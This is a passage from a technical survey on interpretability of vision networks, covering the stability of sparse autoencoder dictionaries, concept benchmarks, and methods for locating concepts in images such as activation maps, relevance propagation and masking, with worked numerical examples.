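The problem remains when concepts are regions rather than directions. Suppose activations fill a regular hexagon. The hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles, so the network could have three scales with two ends each or two categories with three archetypes each. Fel and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is general and suggest using earlier layers and attention weights, which contain information lost in the sum.

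The problem appears in practice when researchers train the same SAE twice. Fel and colleagues compared two dictionaries by pairing their atoms to be as similar as possible, then averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2 that differed only in their random starting values, the average was 0.54. In one comparison, the second most important atom for "rabbit" had no counterpart in the other run with a similarity above 0.58. They suggest, as a rough reading, that about half of the concepts survive from one run to the next. But the average would be the same if every atom had turned by nearly 60 degrees, so it doesn't show how many concepts survive.

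### Archetypal SAEs

The researchers' solution is to limit where atoms can lie. In an ordinary SAE an atom can point anywhere, including in directions unrelated to any real activation. An archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations. Since there are far too many activations to average directly, the researchers first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version also allows small deviations:

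$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, each row of $W$ has non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a correction of limited size. The SAE learns $W$ and $\Lambda$ during training, while $C$ stays fixed.

On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 atoms, the relaxed version was as stable as NMF and reconstructed the activations almost as well as the best ordinary SAEs:

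| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| SAE with a penalty on the codes | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Stability doesn't guarantee that the concepts are right, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time. Part of the agreement between runs may also come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs with the same centres begin with the same dictionary.

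Fel and colleagues therefore tested the method on images with known contents. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each kind of object had an atom that was active when it was present. On DINOv2's activations, relaxed archetypal SAEs were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for TopK SAEs. This difference is larger than it looks, because each set had between 9 and 20 kinds of object, and always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time. However, the dictionaries had exactly one atom for each kind of object, and nobody knows the right number of atoms for a real network.

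### Consistent sparse coding

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace much of the instability to the encoder, the part of an SAE that computes the codes. It has to estimate them in one step, and the SAE then adjusts its atoms to fit these estimates. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation vector $x$, it searches for the best codes for the current dictionary by solving

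$$\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - zD - b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $b$ is a learned constant vector and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large codes. This penalty makes all the codes too small, so the method next recalculates the non-zero ones without it. Only then does it update the dictionary, with an extra penalty if atoms that are active together are too similar.

Choi and colleagues first used artificial activations with known atoms. Each activation had 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms, and they varied the number of atoms and how much their frequencies differed. ConSDL recovered the atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. With about 3,000 equally common atoms, the atoms learned by a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but with about 9,000 atoms, the similarity fell to 0.23. Calculating better codes after training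 barely helped the SAE with 9,000 atoms, because its dictionary was already wrong.

These tests also support the use of stability as evidence. Across methods and settings, dictionaries that agreed more between runs were closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90 (0.99 for codes). But the artificial activations were built as sums of a few directions, so the tests can't show that the same relationship holds if a network's concepts are regions.

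On two vision networks and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries had an average agreement of 0.84 between runs, and its codes had an average of 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 percent higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9 and 13.3 percent higher than the best SAE on each measure. Archetypal SAEs were not among the six. Their score of 0.93 came from different dictionary sizes and training conditions, so these figures don't show whether ConSDL or archetypal SAEs are more stable.

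An agreement score can also be misleading if a dictionary contains many copies of the same atom. Removing the penalty for similar atoms raised agreement on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, from 0.78 to 0.85. But it also raised the number of duplicates from 1 to 5,564, out of 12,288 atoms.

Even a consistent method doesn't settle how many concepts there are. In a small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP, one atom stood for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six related atoms, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Both descriptions may be correct at different levels of detail.

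### Comparing atoms with human concepts

Researchers have no list of true concepts, but they can at least check whether a dictionary includes concepts that people recognise. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then use them to predict the class. Each model has a set of concept directions, and the vectors made by adding these directions in non-negative amounts form a cone. If an SAE has found the human concepts, the bottleneck model's directions should lie in or near the SAE's cone.

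This test favored random dictionaries over trained ones. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a trained SAE's cone covered 17 percent of the bottleneck model's directions, while the cone of an SAE with random weights covered 87 percent. Random atoms are so spread out that mixtures of them can approximate almost any direction. A different measure ranked the two as expected. The trained SAE's codes explained 71 percent of the variance in the bottleneck model's concept scores, and the random SAE's codes explained 32 percent. On photographs of birds, however, the trained SAE's codes explained 96 percent and the random SAE's 85 percent, so a high value there is little evidence of what the SAE has learned.

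*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter benchmark. It uses bird photographs with labels for attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with labels for objects. For each label, the benchmark searches for up to three atoms such that at least one is active when the label applies and none is active when it doesn't. It allows several atoms because an SAE may split a concept, for example into striped birds and birds with visible bellies.

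A good match could still be a coincidence of what appears together in photographs. The benchmark therefore includes pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted, say, or removed an umbrella from a street scene, and people checked the results. The atoms matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the average changes for the added and removed attributes, the score is

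$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

For example, if the atoms for added attributes switch on in half of the pairs and never switch off, and those for removed attributes switch off in 30 percent and never switch on, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the street scenes, where objects are only removed.

The score fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, as it should, but some earlier measures did not. One, which measures how similar an atom's top images are, hardly changed. Another, which tests whether an SAE preserves which images the network represents as similar, was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones.

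Klotz and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on CLIP, with 128 to 4,096 atoms. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edited images. The clearest case was the TopK SAE on birds, whose match with the labels improved up to 2,048 atoms, while its TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, three of the four kinds also responded worse at the largest sizes. All four kinds matched the labels much worse than linear probes trained on the same activations did, so many of the labelled concepts were present in CLIP but had no atom of their own.

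The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This suits someone who wants atoms that match existing labels, but it may undervalue finer concepts. If an SAE splits "golden retriever" into six atoms, a match limited to three atoms can miss part of the concept, even if each of the six stands for something real. The benchmark also does not count atoms for concepts that nobody has labelled, such as the shadows of dogs.

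## Three ways to find where a concept lies in an image

Dictionary atoms and concept activation vectors are directions, so they have no position in a photograph. To locate "wheel" in the photograph of the red pickup truck, researchers have to turn its direction into a heat map. Most of their methods adapt the mathematics of class attribution maps.

### What a class attribution map leaves out

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies to networks such as ResNet that end with global average pooling and a weighted sum. The score for class $c$ is then a sum over channels of an average over positions. Swapping the order of the two operations gives

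$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_p M_c(p), \qquad M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,A_k(p).$$

Here $A_k(p)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, $n$ is the number of positions (49 in ResNet's last feature map), and $w_{ck}$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for class $c$. The map $M_c$ shows how much each position adds to the score, which is the information that pooling discards.

Many networks don't end this way. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore gets its weights from the gradients of the class score. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, restate the method as

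$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad L_c(p) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{ck}\,A_k(p)\Big).$$

In ResNet's last feature map, every gradient for channel $k$ equals $w_{ck}/49$, so Grad-CAM produces the CAM map divided by 49, with negative values replaced by zero.

Both methods add up the channels at each position, and this step removes the information about what the network detected there. Suppose a layer has four positions and two concepts. "Wheel" has the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and a class weight of 1, while "windscreen" has the activations (0, 0, 0, 2) and a class weight of 2. The class map is

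$$1 \times (4,0,0,0) + 2 \times (0,0,0,2) = (4,0,0,4).$$

Two places on the map are equally bright, and nothing marks one as a wheel and the other as a windscreen. A single concept active in both places could have produced the same map.

Achtibat and colleagues use a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, as an example. The class map highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. They then made a separate map for each important channel and found channels for a red spot and for black eyes at the head, and two channels for dots on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for this prediction.

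In vision transformers, even the class map is ambiguous. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted it. A transformer layer has several sets of numbers that could replace the feature map, including the patch tokens before self-attention, the attention weights and the tokens at the end of the layer. If the network computes the class score from the class token alone, the patch tokens that leave the last layer have zero gradients, so using them gives a blank map. A common choice is the patch tokens just before self-attention, which can still influence the class token.

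### Reading the concept activation map

The simplest way to locate a concept is to look at where in the layer it is active. Researchers project the vector at each position onto the concept's direction $v$, then enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the photograph. Aysel and colleagues call their version concept activation mapping, or CoAM:

$$F_v(p) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k\,A_k(p),$$

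where $d$ is the number of channels. This is the CAM formula with the concept's direction in place of the class weights (the factor $1/d$ only changes the scale). Each concept now gets its own map, so "wheel" and "windscreen" in the example remain separate.

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same formula. They compute the concept activation vector as a difference of means and average it over positions, so that a wheel counts equally wherever it appears in the photograph. They then set negative values in the map to zero and rescale the rest.

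The rescaling makes maps of different photographs comparable. De Santis and colleagues set 0 and 1 from the maps of the random images and of the concept examples, because scaling each map to its own highest value would produce a bright spot even in a photograph without a wheel. They compute the contraharmonic mean of each random-image and concept-example map, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values, and take the median over each set. For a map with the values (0, 0, 1, 3), the ordinary mean is 1 and the contraharmonic mean is 10/4 = 2.5. The contraharmonic mean is closer to the high values, which suits a concept that covers only a small part of an image. *ConEx* (2026) also weights the channels by a position-free direction, but scales each map by the highest activation for the average concept example.

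For a sparse autoencoder, the map is an atom's code at each patch. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) encodes every patch token from CLIP's last layer separately and displays each atom's strengths as a heat map. Because CLIP's patch features are noisy, *CFM* first smooths them by pooling patches with similar features in DINO, another vision network. This makes the maps cleaner, but part of their neatness comes from how DINO groups patches rather than from CLIP.

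Once a concept's direction is known, producing its activation map takes one run of the network and a few multiplications, and each extra concept adds almost no computation. De Santis and colleagues report 1 to 2 minutes for seven layers, but that includes a much slower calculation of how much the concept contributes to a class score.

However, the resolution is low. The truck's wheel may correspond to only one or two positions in ResNet's last feature map. Enlarging this 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels smooths its edges but adds no detail. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches gives a grid twice as fine in each direction.

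The values in the grid can also be misleading. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) shows a vision-language model's maps for a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The maps for "animal" and "person" highlight the same region, although there is no person. Many patches on the car are no more active for "car" than the background is. In a dataset of labelled surfaces and materials, only about 40 percent of the tokens labelled with a concept were more active for it than 98 percent of the tokens from images without it, even in the best layers. A dark area in a concept activation map is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent there.

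The direction itself can also cause errors. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50. For each object, they then trained a second probe to recognise photographs that the first had wrongly classified as containing the object. The second probes were trained without any photographs of the object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes. Much of a probe's accuracy can thus come from things that merely accompany the object, and these can appear in the probe's map.

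To make the problem visible, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split the probe's output among the positions:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{b}{n} + \sum_k v_k(p)\,A_k(p).$$

The probe has a constant $b$ and may have a different weight $v_k(p)$ for each position. The values add up exactly to the probe's output before thresholding. For "car", the maps often highlighted wheels and the road. Probes fitted to marked regions gave maps that covered the cars more evenly.

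For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the photograph. The researchers suspect that this corner helps the probe recognise outdoor scenes, perhaps by the sky. But a sky detector should respond to the whole sky, so they also suspect that padding contributes. Padding is the border of extra values that convolutional layers add around an image, and it can give a network information about absolute position. Probes with the same weights at all positions had this problem much less often.

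Even with a perfect direction, the map shows only where in the layer the concept is active. Because receptive fields can be as wide as the photograph, the formula doesn't establish which parts of the image contribute to the concept, though Aysel and colleagues describe CoAM as showing this.

### Tracing the activation back to pixels

Researchers can find the pixels that make a concept active by working backwards through the network. They choose a number $z$ to explain, such as the concept's activation at one position or its total over the whole grid. The gradient $\partial z/\partial x_i$ measures how fast $z$ changes with pixel $i$. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives a simple estimate of the pixel's contribution to $z$.

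Gradients can miss an input's contribution because they describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose a concept's activation depends on a single input $x$ and is capped at 1, so that $z = \min(1, x)$. At $x = 3$ the gradient is 0, although reducing the input to 0 would lower the activation from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over a path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplying by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/3 and the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

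Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, developed a gradient method for concept activation vectors. They keep only the activations with the largest weights in the vector and compute how these change with each pixel. To reduce noise, they repeat this for 15 copies of the image with random noise $g_j$ added. One version of the map is the average squared gradient,

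$$m = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\left(\frac{\partial f_C(x+g_j)}{\partial (x+g_j)}\right)^2,$$

where $f_C$ stands for the selected activations. Squaring removes the sign, so the map can't distinguish pixels that strengthen the concept from pixels that weaken it.

The researchers tested the method on artificial images of overlapping shapes and on photographs of faces. The maps had a value for every pixel, but they were sparse and scattered and often included shapes unrelated to the concept. For "lipstick" they often also highlighted the cheeks, and for "bald" they consistently failed.

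*Concept backpropagation* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) uses gradients to change an image until a probe detects a concept. Changing the pixels directly could add large amounts of faint noise that triggered the probe but didn't show how the network represents the concept in ordinary images. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore changed the image's compressed representation in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Pixel gradients alone may likewise point to patterns that affect the concept but that people can't interpret.

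Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a rule for dividing up the output. It starts with a score and passes it backwards as "relevance", layer by layer. If unit $j$ has the relevance $R_j$, the share that goes to its input $i$ is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the input's activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. For example, if two inputs contribute 2 and 4 to a unit with a relevance of 3, they receive 1 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 5 and −4, a relevance of 1 turns into 5 and −4. Researchers therefore use modified rules for some layers, and the map depends partly on which they choose.

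Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), by Achtibat and colleagues, adds a filter to this process. The relevance starts at a class score, such as "dog". When it reaches the layer with the concept, the method keeps only the relevance of the chosen channel, such as one for fur, and sets the rest to zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j,$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The remaining relevance continues down to the pixels. A map takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, and its values add up to the concept's contribution to the class score.

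CRP starts from a class score, so its maps show how a concept affects that score, not just what made the concept active. Achtibat and colleagues compared four channels of a VGG-16 network that respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, their activation maps were partly similar. But in the CRP maps for the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a laptop, the pattern was almost reversed. A blank CRP map can therefore mean that a concept is active but has no effect on that class. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of networks that detect deepfakes, avoids this confusion with separate maps for where a concept is present and for how much it contributes to the output.

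To explain the concept itself, researchers can start the backward pass at its activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) do this for atoms in CLIP. They pass relevance back through the sparse autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer, using a version of LRP designed for self-attention. This takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each atom.

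Tracing is also the only one of these methods that can locate a concept in the class token without altering the image, because that token belongs to no patch and so has no activation map. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to connect an atom in the class token with atoms in the patch tokens. The patch-token atoms have positions and can be interpreted separately, so the result gives both a location and some indication of what the network detected there.

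The number that researchers choose to explain can change the map considerably. Goldberg and colleagues first explained the average similarity between a photograph's token vectors and the general direction for a concept. The resulting map for "person" highlighted jars and pans, which probably often appear with people. They then replaced the general direction with the average of the photograph's most strongly activated tokens, and the map concentrated on the person. The second method works only if the photograph has at least one token above the threshold for the concept.

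Another option is to build a network that makes the tracing exact. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, use layers called B-cos transforms, which have no added constants. For an input $x$, a unit with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 computes

$$f(x) = (w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(w,x)\rvert^{B-1},$$

where the setting $B$ controls how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as $w$. For any given image, the whole network up to the concept then acts as a single weighted sum of the pixels. The pixel contributions add up exactly to the concept's activation, without enlarging a coarse grid.

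This method works only on networks trained specially for it. The exact sum also doesn't predict how the output would change if part of the image were missing. For example, with $B = 2$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the output is 5, of which the first input contributes 1.8. Setting that input to zero lowers the output by 2.44, to 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56, because the cosine also falls, from 1 to 0.8.

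### Masking parts of the image

The effect of removing something can be measured directly. Researchers cover a region $S$ of the image $x$ with a masking value, run the network again and record how far the concept's activation falls:

$$\Delta(S) = z(x) - z(x_{\setminus S}),$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with that region covered. Repeating this for many regions gives a map. The method needs no gradients and works the same way for convolutional networks and transformers.

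Lucieri and colleagues slid a black square, 30 pixels wide, across the image in steps of 10 pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 20 × 20 = 400 masked images, or 38,025 with steps of a single pixel. Each run of the network gives the activations of every concept in the layer, so the same 400 runs are enough for a whole dictionary of concepts. Tracing is much faster for one concept, but the time it takes rises with the number of concepts.

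In their tests, masking produced clearer maps than gradients did, and these maps matched the labelled regions better. They could also separate overlapping shapes. The maps revealed misnamed concepts in a network that classified faces as male or female. Its direction for "sideburns" located beards in general, never sideburns. Its direction for "bald" located bald heads but often responded to hats too.

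The size of the square limits the resolution. A large square covers the wheel, the wheel arch and part of the road, so the map is blurred. A small one may leave enough of the wheel visible for the concept to stay active. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) presents two methods that learn the mask instead by searching for the image regions whose removal most affects a class prediction. Lucieri and colleagues suggest applying such methods to concepts, which would allow flexible shapes and need fewer runs.

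Masking one region at a time fails when the image contains more evidence than is needed to activate the concept. Suppose the activation depends only on the most visible wheel, and the image shows two equally clear ones. Covering either wheel changes nothing, so the map is blank at both, although covering them together would remove the activation. Finding such cases requires masking combinations of regions, which soon takes as much computation as Harsanyi interactions.

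The masked image is also unnatural. Training photographs rarely have a black square in the middle, so the activation may change because of the square itself and not the loss of what it covers. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that this shift away from normal images can distort results. In the experiment by Hesse and colleagues, even random patches lowered the mean activation in VGG19 by about 10 percent, although some may have covered something relevant.

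Lucieri and colleagues suggest filling the gap with a plausible background, a technique called inpainting. This makes the image look more natural but adds another source of error, because a program filling the gap under a truck's body may well paint a new wheel.

### Four patches, two answers

A small example shows how the procedures can disagree even when each works as intended. Suppose an image has four patches with the inputs $x = (3, 0, 0, 0)$, so all the evidence is in the first patch. The concept's activation at patch $i$ is

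$$z_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j x_j - 2x_i\Big).$$

The sum includes $x_i$ itself, so the formula adds the inputs of the other three patches and subtracts the patch's own. At the first patch, this gives max(0, 3 − 6) = 0. At each of the others it gives 3, so the activation map is (0, 3, 3, 3) and the total activation is 9.

Masking the first patch by setting its input to 0 makes all four activations 0 and lowers the total by 9. Masking any other patch changes nothing, because its input is already 0. Tracing with LRP also assigns all 9 units to the first patch, because each of the three active positions gets its entire activation of 3 from that patch.

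| Procedure | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation map | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient of the total activation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP from the total activation | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall after masking with 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall after masking with 1 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The plain gradient is positive for the three empty patches because adding evidence there would raise the total. In the last row, replacing an empty patch with a poor masking value, 1, adds evidence that wasn't in the image and raises the total activation from 9 to 10.

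The activation map (0, 3, 3, 3) correctly shows that the concept is active at the last three positions, but it leaves out the first patch, which caused the activation. The values in the activation map and in the LRP map both add up to 9, so researchers can't use the sum to choose between them. The activation map is the right one for finding which positions pass the concept on to later layers, but not for finding what in the image made the concept active. Han and colleagues report atoms in CLIP that behave similarly, so the difference also matters in real networks.

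## Why a concept can be active in one place and depend on another

In the four-patch example, the concept was active at three positions because of evidence at a fourth. In trained networks, too, a concept can be active in a different place from the evidence for it. In a convolutional network, information moves sideways a little at each layer because neighbouring filters overlap. In a vision transformer, self-attention can move information across the whole image in a single layer.

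### How much of its receptive field an activation uses

In the last layer of a 50-layer ResNet, even a corner activation has a receptive field that covers the whole photograph. But the receptive field is only an upper limit on the region that influences the activation. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by computing the gradient of the activation with respect to that pixel. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

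Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths connect them to the activation. Take a single row of pixels and three layers of filters, each 3 pixels wide with all weights equal to 1. The theoretical receptive field is 7 pixels wide, and the numbers of paths from these pixels to the activation are

$$1,\ 3,\ 6,\ 7,\ 6,\ 3,\ 1.$$

The central pixel has seven times the influence of a pixel at either end. In a two-dimensional image, this ratio applies both horizontally and vertically, so the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 times the influence of a corner pixel.

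With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers of filters with width $k$ and equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}},$$

so the effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to it. Going from 3 layers to 12 in the example widens the theoretical field from 7 pixels to 25, but the standard deviation only doubles, from 1.4 to 2.8.

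In artificial networks, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Filters that move in steps of two pixels widen the effective field. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, narrow it, and ResNets have many of them. The prediction assumes equal or random weights, but training changes both the weights and the field. In some networks, the field starts small and grows during training. Raghu and colleagues found that effective fields in trained ResNets were very local in the early layers and widened gradually with depth.

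An activation at the lower left of the grid is therefore likely to depend mostly on the lower left of the photograph. But effective fields are averages over many images, so any single image may be an exception. The field can also be off-centre. Suppose every filter has the weights (1, 0, 0), so that each activation copies the value one position to its left. After ten such layers, each activation depends on a single pixel ten positions away, at the edge of its theoretical field. A trained network is unlikely to be this extreme, but filters with more weight on one side also shift the effective field towards that side.

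### Enlarged heat maps in prototype networks

This matters for prototype networks, which explain a prediction by pointing to parts of the image. The best known, ProtoPNet, compares the vector at each position of the last feature map with learned vectors called prototypes, each of which stands for a part of a training image, such as a bird's beak. Each prototype's highest similarity across all positions counts towards a class. To display the match, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values.

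*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) objects that a score's position in the grid doesn't determine which pixels produced it, since that depends on the layers in between. The box covers perhaps 5 percent of the photograph, but the score may depend on much more of it. The paper concludes that no earlier network of this kind reliably tied its prototypes to object parts. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) offers a way to test for the same problem.

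Direct evidence also shows that pixels outside the box matter. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) cites work in which changing parts of the background or adding noise changed the map.

One remedy is to trace the similarity score back to the pixels. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) does this from the position with the highest score and displays only the 2 percent of pixels that matter most. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) also uses relevance propagation instead of enlargement, because enlargement assumes that the network preserves positions. Concept activation maps from the last layer of a convolutional network depend on the same assumption.

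### How self-attention spreads a concept

Suppose a transformer has three patch tokens, and the concept "wheel" has strengths (1, 0, 0) in them. If self-attention adds the average of all three tokens to each one, the strengths become (1.33, 0.33, 0.33). After a second such layer, they are (2, 1, 1). The token over the wheel still leads by 1, but the other two now have half its strength. A heat map with a low threshold would mark the whole image as "wheel".

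Real attention weights aren't equal, and they differ between a layer's heads. For each head, Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it received information from, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers of their transformers, some heads drew mainly on nearby patches and others on the whole image. In the highest layers, every head drew on the whole image. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet had far fewer early local heads, so these heads seem to require a lot of training data.

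The effective receptive fields accordingly became much more global about halfway through the network, although a token's own patch still stood out. It stood out largely because the skip connections pass on each token's previous vector. The output of self-attention, measured before the network added that vector back, depended much less on the token's own patch.

### "Elsewhere" concepts

A concept can even be active everywhere except on the object it depends on. Fel and colleagues found this in DINOv2 when they looked for the atoms that mattered most to linear classifiers of ImageNet classes. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three atoms was active across much of the photograph but not on the animal. The activation disappeared when the researchers masked the animal, even though the atom looked like a background detector from its activation map.

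They call these atoms "Elsewhere" concepts and summarise their content as "not the object, but the object exists". For a rabbit on grass, the concept activation map highlights the grass, while the map made by masking highlights the rabbit. Someone who saw only the activation map might conclude that the classifier recognised rabbits by the grass around them. This mistake would be easy to make because some classifiers do rely on backgrounds.

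Fel and colleagues suggest that such concepts may help to outline objects or contrast them with their surroundings. A simpler possibility is that self-attention spreads the information that a rabbit is present to every patch. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each token with only about eight atoms, and on the rabbit itself, atoms for ears and fur may fill those slots. The concept's absence over the rabbit would then come partly from the SAE. To check this, one could project the original activations onto the direction of the concept's atom and see whether its strength is also low over the rabbit.

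The atoms rank high partly because they cover much of the image. Fel and colleagues calculate an atom's importance by multiplying its average strength over the tokens by its effect on the class score, so an atom active on most of the photograph has an advantage over one active on two patches of ear. This advantage does not affect the masking result, which shows that these atoms depend on an object outside the area where they are active.

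### Concepts with no place in the image

Some concepts have no position at all. To find atoms tied to particular tokens, Fel and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activation was spread over DINOv2's 261 tokens, across 1.4 million images. Their measure was entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of an atom's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

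It is 0 for an atom active on a single token, 2 for one spread evenly over the four register tokens, and about 8 for one spread evenly over all 261 tokens.

Most atoms had high entropy, so they could occur anywhere in an image, but hundreds were active only on register tokens. These atoms seemed to respond to properties of the whole photograph, such as its lighting, motion blur, wide-angle distortion or artistic style. Only one atom was active exclusively on the class token. It was active in every image, and Fel and colleagues compare it to an identity document for that token.

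A register belongs to no patch, so these atoms have no concept activation map. Tracing or masking can still produce a map of the pixels that influence them, but that map may not show everywhere the concept is present. For example, if the camera moved, the whole photograph of the truck is blurred, but a map for "motion blur" might highlight the edges of the truck because blur is easiest to detect there.

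Patch tokens can also stop representing their own part of the image. In large vision transformers, a few tokens over plain background may store information about the whole image, which the other tokens then use. Darcet and colleagues introduced registers, extra tokens where the network can store this information instead. In a transformer without registers, a bright spot over empty sky in a heatmap may therefore be unrelated to the sky.

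Position concepts are active in a clear part of the patch grid but need not depend on what the picture shows there. DINOv2's atoms for left, right and bottom can get their information from the position embeddings that the network adds to its patches at the start, so masking the left side of a photograph may not remove the "left" concept.

Fel and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify a token's exact position from its activations. The classifiers were almost perfect in the early layers and remained accurate up to layer 8 of 12, then fell sharply. By the last layers, the directions that encode position spanned only a plane, which is enough for a rough horizontal and vertical coordinate. A "wheel" probe may therefore still learn to respond to tokens near the bottom of the image as well as to wheels, even if it uses the same weights at every position.

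### Why one object breaks into fragments

Even when a concept is active in the right area, its map may have holes. For example, one atom covers part of a hedge and a second covers the patches in between, so neither is the hedge concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) traces part of this problem to how researchers train SAEs.

The usual training objective adds up a separate cost for each patch: the error in rebuilding its activation vector plus a penalty on its codes. The arrangement of the patches doesn't enter into the sum. If $H$ contains the activation vectors of one image, $Z$ their codes, $D$ the dictionary and $P$ any reordering of the patches, then

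$$\mathcal{L}(PZ, D; PH) = \mathcal{L}(Z, D; H).$$

Shuffling the vectors after the network has computed them does not change the value of the objective. The objective treats the concepts in one patch as statistically independent of those in the next.

Suppose a hedge covers four patches in a row, and two atoms describe leaves equally well. The SAE can use the first atom for all four patches, with strengths (1, 1, 1, 1), or alternate between the atoms, with strengths (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Both solutions have the same loss, so training doesn't favor using one atom throughout.

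Real activations aren't independent in this way. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones throughout the network.

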